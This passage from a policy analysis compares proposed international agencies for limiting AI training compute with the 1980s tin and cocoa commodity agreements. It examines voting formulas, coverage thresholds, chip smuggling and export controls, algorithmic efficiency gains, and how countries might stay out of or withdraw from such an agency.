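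Smuggling makes the count harder still. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. The 5 percent figure for Chinese ownership excludes these chips, and a government would have to admit to having smuggled chips to get votes for them.

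Any list of shares would also become misleading much faster than the tin treaty's fixed percentages did. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, the chips on a treaty's list will make up 16 percent of the total two years later.

### The cocoa formula applied to compute

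The 1980 cocoa formula gave each side 100 votes to divide equally among its members and 900 to divide proportionally, with a cap of 300 for any one country. Suppose 20 countries hold all of the world's AI compute: the United States with 72 percent, China with 10 percent and, for simplicity, 18 others with 1 percent each. The table shows their votes before the cap.

| Members | Coverage | United States | China | Other 18 | Total votes |
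|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100% | 653 | 95 | 252 | 1,000 |
| Without the United States | 28% | – | 327 | 673 | 1,000 |
| Without China | 90% | 725 | – | 275 | 1,000 |

If the United States stays out, China's votes more than triple, although it has no more chips than before. The other 18 countries have 673 votes, just over two thirds of the total, so they could pass any decision without China while having 18 percent of the world's compute.

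China's absence has a smaller effect on coverage but an important one on control. If all 20 countries join, the United States is 14 votes short of a two-thirds majority. Without China, it has 725 votes, which is enough on its own. But joining would give China little protection, because each of the 18 other countries has 14 votes and the United States would need the support of only one of them.

The 300-vote cap would take away more than half of the United States' 653 votes, leaving it with 72 percent of the compute and too few votes to block a two-thirds majority of the full council. In the cocoa treaty's list, the largest exporter had only 26 percent of exports, so the cap took few votes from anyone. The American government would be very unlikely to accept such a cap on decisions about its own companies. Without a cap, however, other countries would be joining a council that the United States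 could nearly run alone.

China's votes also depend on the measure. With every country in the agency and no cap on votes, China would have about 50 votes if the agency counted compute by owner, 95 if it counted compute by location, and 167 if it counted chips without adjusting for their computing power. Governments negotiating a treaty would each argue for the measure that suited them.

The cocoa treaty could enter into force only if exporters with 80 percent of listed exports joined. The same threshold applied to compute would also give odd results. The other 19 countries could not bring an AI treaty into force without the United States, but the United States and China could do so by themselves, with 82 percent of compute. A threshold of 70 percent would let the United States form an agency with no other members.

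A further drawback of allocating votes by compute is that a country would gain votes by building more data centres, even though the agency's purpose would be to restrain what data centres do. Votes by cocoa exports did not have this drawback under the 1980 treaty, because the treaty set no limit on exports. The agency could fix the shares of votes at a certain date, but compute is growing so fast that they would soon bear little relation to the chips each member had.

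The formula also covers only the exporting half of the cocoa council. The nearest equivalent of the importers would be the countries that have few advanced chips but would suffer if something went wrong, and no trade figure measures their stake.

### What outsiders would gain from members' restraint

Belfield compares AI chips with nuclear material, and Finke draws on treaties about weapons and the environment. Neither relies on the comparison with tin and cocoa, which is an inference from the commodity record.

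Brazil could sell its tin at a price that other producers were supporting. An AI agency that limited training would not raise a price in the same way, but developers outside it could still benefit. If members stopped training more capable models, customers who wanted them would have to buy from outsiders. Members' developers would also need fewer chips for training. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so manufacturers could easily sell the chips they no longer needed elsewhere unless governments stopped them.

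The reward would not be immediate, unlike Brazil's. An AI developer that is behind the members has nothing better to sell until it catches up with the level at which they stopped, and Scher and colleagues would let members keep using their existing models in the meantime. The outsider would need money for chips during those years, and a government might provide it for strategic reasons.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. Finke similarly puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

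These estimates suggest that China is the closest parallel to Brazil in the tin market. It has the chips, the developers and a large home market, as Brazil had the ore and the smelters. Most other countries are closer to the small cocoa exporters whose absence in 1981 hardly mattered. But a rich country might quickly buy a large stock of chips, while a small cocoa exporter could not double its crop in a year.

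### One outside developer may be enough

A commodity agreement weakens incrementally as more supply falls outside it. An agreement with 74 percent coverage is better than one with 52 percent, but either may work for some time.

Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. On this view, an agency with 95 percent of the world's compute could keep all its members within the limits and still fail because of one developer outside. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

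When compute grows quickly, outsiders' share of it can fall while the amount they have rises. Suppose outsiders have 10 of the world's 100 units of compute. A year later the world has 250 units, and the agency has raised its coverage from 90 to 95 percent. Outsiders now have 12.5 units. Judged by the share it covers, as a commodity agreement would be, the agency has become stronger, but outside developers can train larger models than before.

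A small share of advanced chips outside the agency's control might matter. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. By contrast, smuggled tin equal to a tenth of world exports made the tin council's surplus worse, but no single cargo could have ruined the council.

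Coverage still matters for less extreme harms. People also fear that AI will cause unemployment or make cyberattacks more common, and those harms may well grow with the number and power of the models in use. An agency that covered 90 percent of compute could reduce them considerably. On any of these views, an outsider with a few hundred chips poses little danger today. The risk of the most extreme harm depends on whether any outsider has enough compute to pass the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where that level is, so they set their limits low. They would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside monitored facilities.

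Whether the agency needs to cover nearly all frontier computing power depends on which harm it is trying to prevent and how likely that harm is. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. A government that thought the chance was far lower could reasonably accept an agency without one of the large holders of computing power, as Britain accepted a tin agreement without Brazil, Bolivia or the United States.

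### Denying chips to outsiders

The tin council could not stop Brazil from mining its own ore, and the 1975 cocoa treaty limited only members' purchases from outsiders. Members of an AI agency may have a stronger tool, because they could cut off something outsiders need to produce at all.

Belfield explains that this might work because many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide. Each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. Access to chips could also be a reason to join. Côte d'Ivoire benefited from the cocoa council's purchases without being a member, but a country outside a chip agreement would get no chips from it.

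Existing American export controls show that denying technology to a large rival can hold it back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could be about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

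But China has found ways around the controls. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of its AI compute. Renting was generally legal, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls who uses the chips as well as where they are, which an international agency would also have to do. It is too new to show how many companies will comply. It may be harder to enforce than a ban on shipping chips, because a data centre can change customers more quickly than it can move.

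Trade records suggest how hard it would be to track chips across borders. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The cocoa council's border documents had to account for beans that any customs officer could recognise, but an AI agency's officials would also have to establish who was using a machine after it crossed the border.

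The agency's ability to withhold chips from a country outside it also depends on which country that is. The United States and its partners could withhold them from China or a smaller country, but the agency could hardly withhold Nvidia's chips from the United States, where Nvidia is based. Its members might still have some influence through the supply chain, since nearly all advanced AI chips are assembled into finished units, or packaged, in Taiwan. If votes were allocated by compute, a place with few data centres of its own might have hardly any votes even if it were essential to enforcement. China would also probably oppose Taiwan's joining in its own name.

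High tin prices helped to pay for mines outside the tin agreement. A long denial of foreign chips could similarly increase China's own production, because the shortage gives China a reason to pay for its own factories. So far, though, the controls seem to have slowed those factories too, because they also restrict the equipment and memory that Huawei needs.

### Better algorithms reduce the compute needed

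Even if members could stop every chip shipment, an outsider could make better use of the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth.

Suppose members freeze their largest training run and their algorithms, and the largest run an outsider can afford is a tenth of that size. The time it needs to catch up is

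months = 12 × log(10) / log(*c* × *a*)

where *c* is the yearly growth in the outsider's compute and *a* is the yearly gain in the efficiency of its algorithms.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Outsider gets no more chips | Outsider's compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 30 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 14 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 10 months |

All of these times would double if the outsider began with a hundredth of the members' compute. The table favors the outsider by assuming that one country could match the progress of the whole world's researchers after those in member countries had stopped. A small country probably could not. Even so, cutting off chips delays the outsider by only five months if its algorithms improve sixfold a year, compared with 11 months if they improve threefold.

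Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. Otherwise, they warn, the agency would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

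A fixed threshold would therefore weaken each year. To hold the permitted capability constant for three years, members would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² if efficiency tripled each year, or to about 5 × 10²¹ if it rose sixfold each year. Many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed provide for revision. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to review the limit, and Heim and Koessler suggest a review as often as every couple of months.

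An AI agency that needed a two-thirds majority to lower its threshold could face the same deadlock as the tin council, where Malaysia could block a lower floor price. An outsider's progress would make agreement harder, because members that feared the outsider would want a lower threshold, while members that wanted to compete with it would oppose one.

### Staying out and leaving under the four proposals

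Scher and colleagues give the most attention to countries that stay out. Members would first offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would also control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, and add sanctions and visa bans if necessary. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. Commodity agreements had no comparable measures. Malaysia could send ministers to Brazil, for example, but nobody proposed closing Brazil's mines.

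The plan assumes that the United States and China both want the limit enough to enforce it on everyone else. Scher and colleagues say that neither government did in mid-2025, so they propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and steps to build trust.

Belfield's proposed agency relies mainly on access to chips. A country that stayed outside could keep using the chips it already had, but it could not import new ones. This penalty would grow for a country that makes no advanced chips, because its stock would soon be a small part of the world's. But China could replace some of the missing imports, and the United States designs the leading chips itself, so the agreement is weakest against the two countries that matter most. Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint project and leave agreements with adversaries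 to the last phase, whereas Scher and colleagues would start with an agreement that includes China.

The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues sets conditions for models above a threshold. Its safety institutes could pause a dangerous project in a member country, but the developer might then move to a country outside the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues want an international agreement partly because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. If a large state stayed out, some of that competitive pressure would remain, even if every member passed its audits.

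Finke deals mainly with countries leaving the agreement. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it, while some much weaker countries do not. By Epoch's figures, those signatories would have at least 82 percent of the world's compute. They would press the rest to join, but Finke does not assume that they could prevent or predict a build-up of chips elsewhere. He also assumes that they could not shut down each other's AI development by technical means. The great powers would then keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

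A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had occurred, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that was far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of about that length or shorter. The 1980 cocoa treaty required only 90 days.

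More governments may sign an agreement with such a clause because it assures them that joining will not leave them helpless. But a single outsider could then set off the agreement's collapse. Brazil's expected growth only made tin producers oppose deeper cuts, whereas members of an AI agency could give notice of withdrawal as soon as an outsider began to build, before it had trained anything. Once one large member left, the others would have a stronger reason to leave too.

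To make an orderly end more likely, Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Members would then relax the limit in steps. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed includes conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by single countries, and even that can lead to disputes. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

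### A small core or broad membership

The best argument for a small core is that two governments could agree on real limits before it was too late. The United States and China together have 82 percent of the compute and most frontier developers. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can respond quickly, which matters a great deal if the threshold needs lowering every year. The 1980 cocoa treaty, by contrast, took four conferences to negotiate.

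An agreement between two large members may also be more stable than one among many. In the cartel example with two equal firms, each stays because its departure would end the arrangement. Similarly, if the United States or China left, it could not expect the other to keep restraining itself. But the firms in the example are equal, and a country with 72 percent of the compute may believe it would win an open race against one with 10 percent.

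The first argument for broad membership is enforcement. The chips that reached China illegally, or served it from abroad, passed through countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which have little frontier AI of their own. An agreement between the United States and China would not let inspectors into data centres in these countries or require local customs officers to share records. If one outside developer could cause the harm the agency is meant to prevent, the agency also has to stop another large stock of chips from building up outside its reach, which is easier with the host country's help.

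Countries may join an agreement without meeting its obligations, however. China exceeded its tin quota after joining the producers' association, and Côte d'Ivoire joined the cocoa agreement but fell behind on its levies. A government that joined an AI agency to obtain chips, but could not or would not inspect its data centres, would increase the agency's coverage but make its figures less reliable.

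Scher and colleagues try to combine the two by letting a small council make the decisions while as many countries as possible accept the limits. This would avoid giving dozens of governments a veto, but countries without a seat on the council would be asked to admit inspectors and give up advanced AI on terms set by the two largest powers. In commodity councils, even the smallest producers had a few votes. Countries such as Malaysia might demand at least a few votes before helping to police the chip trade.
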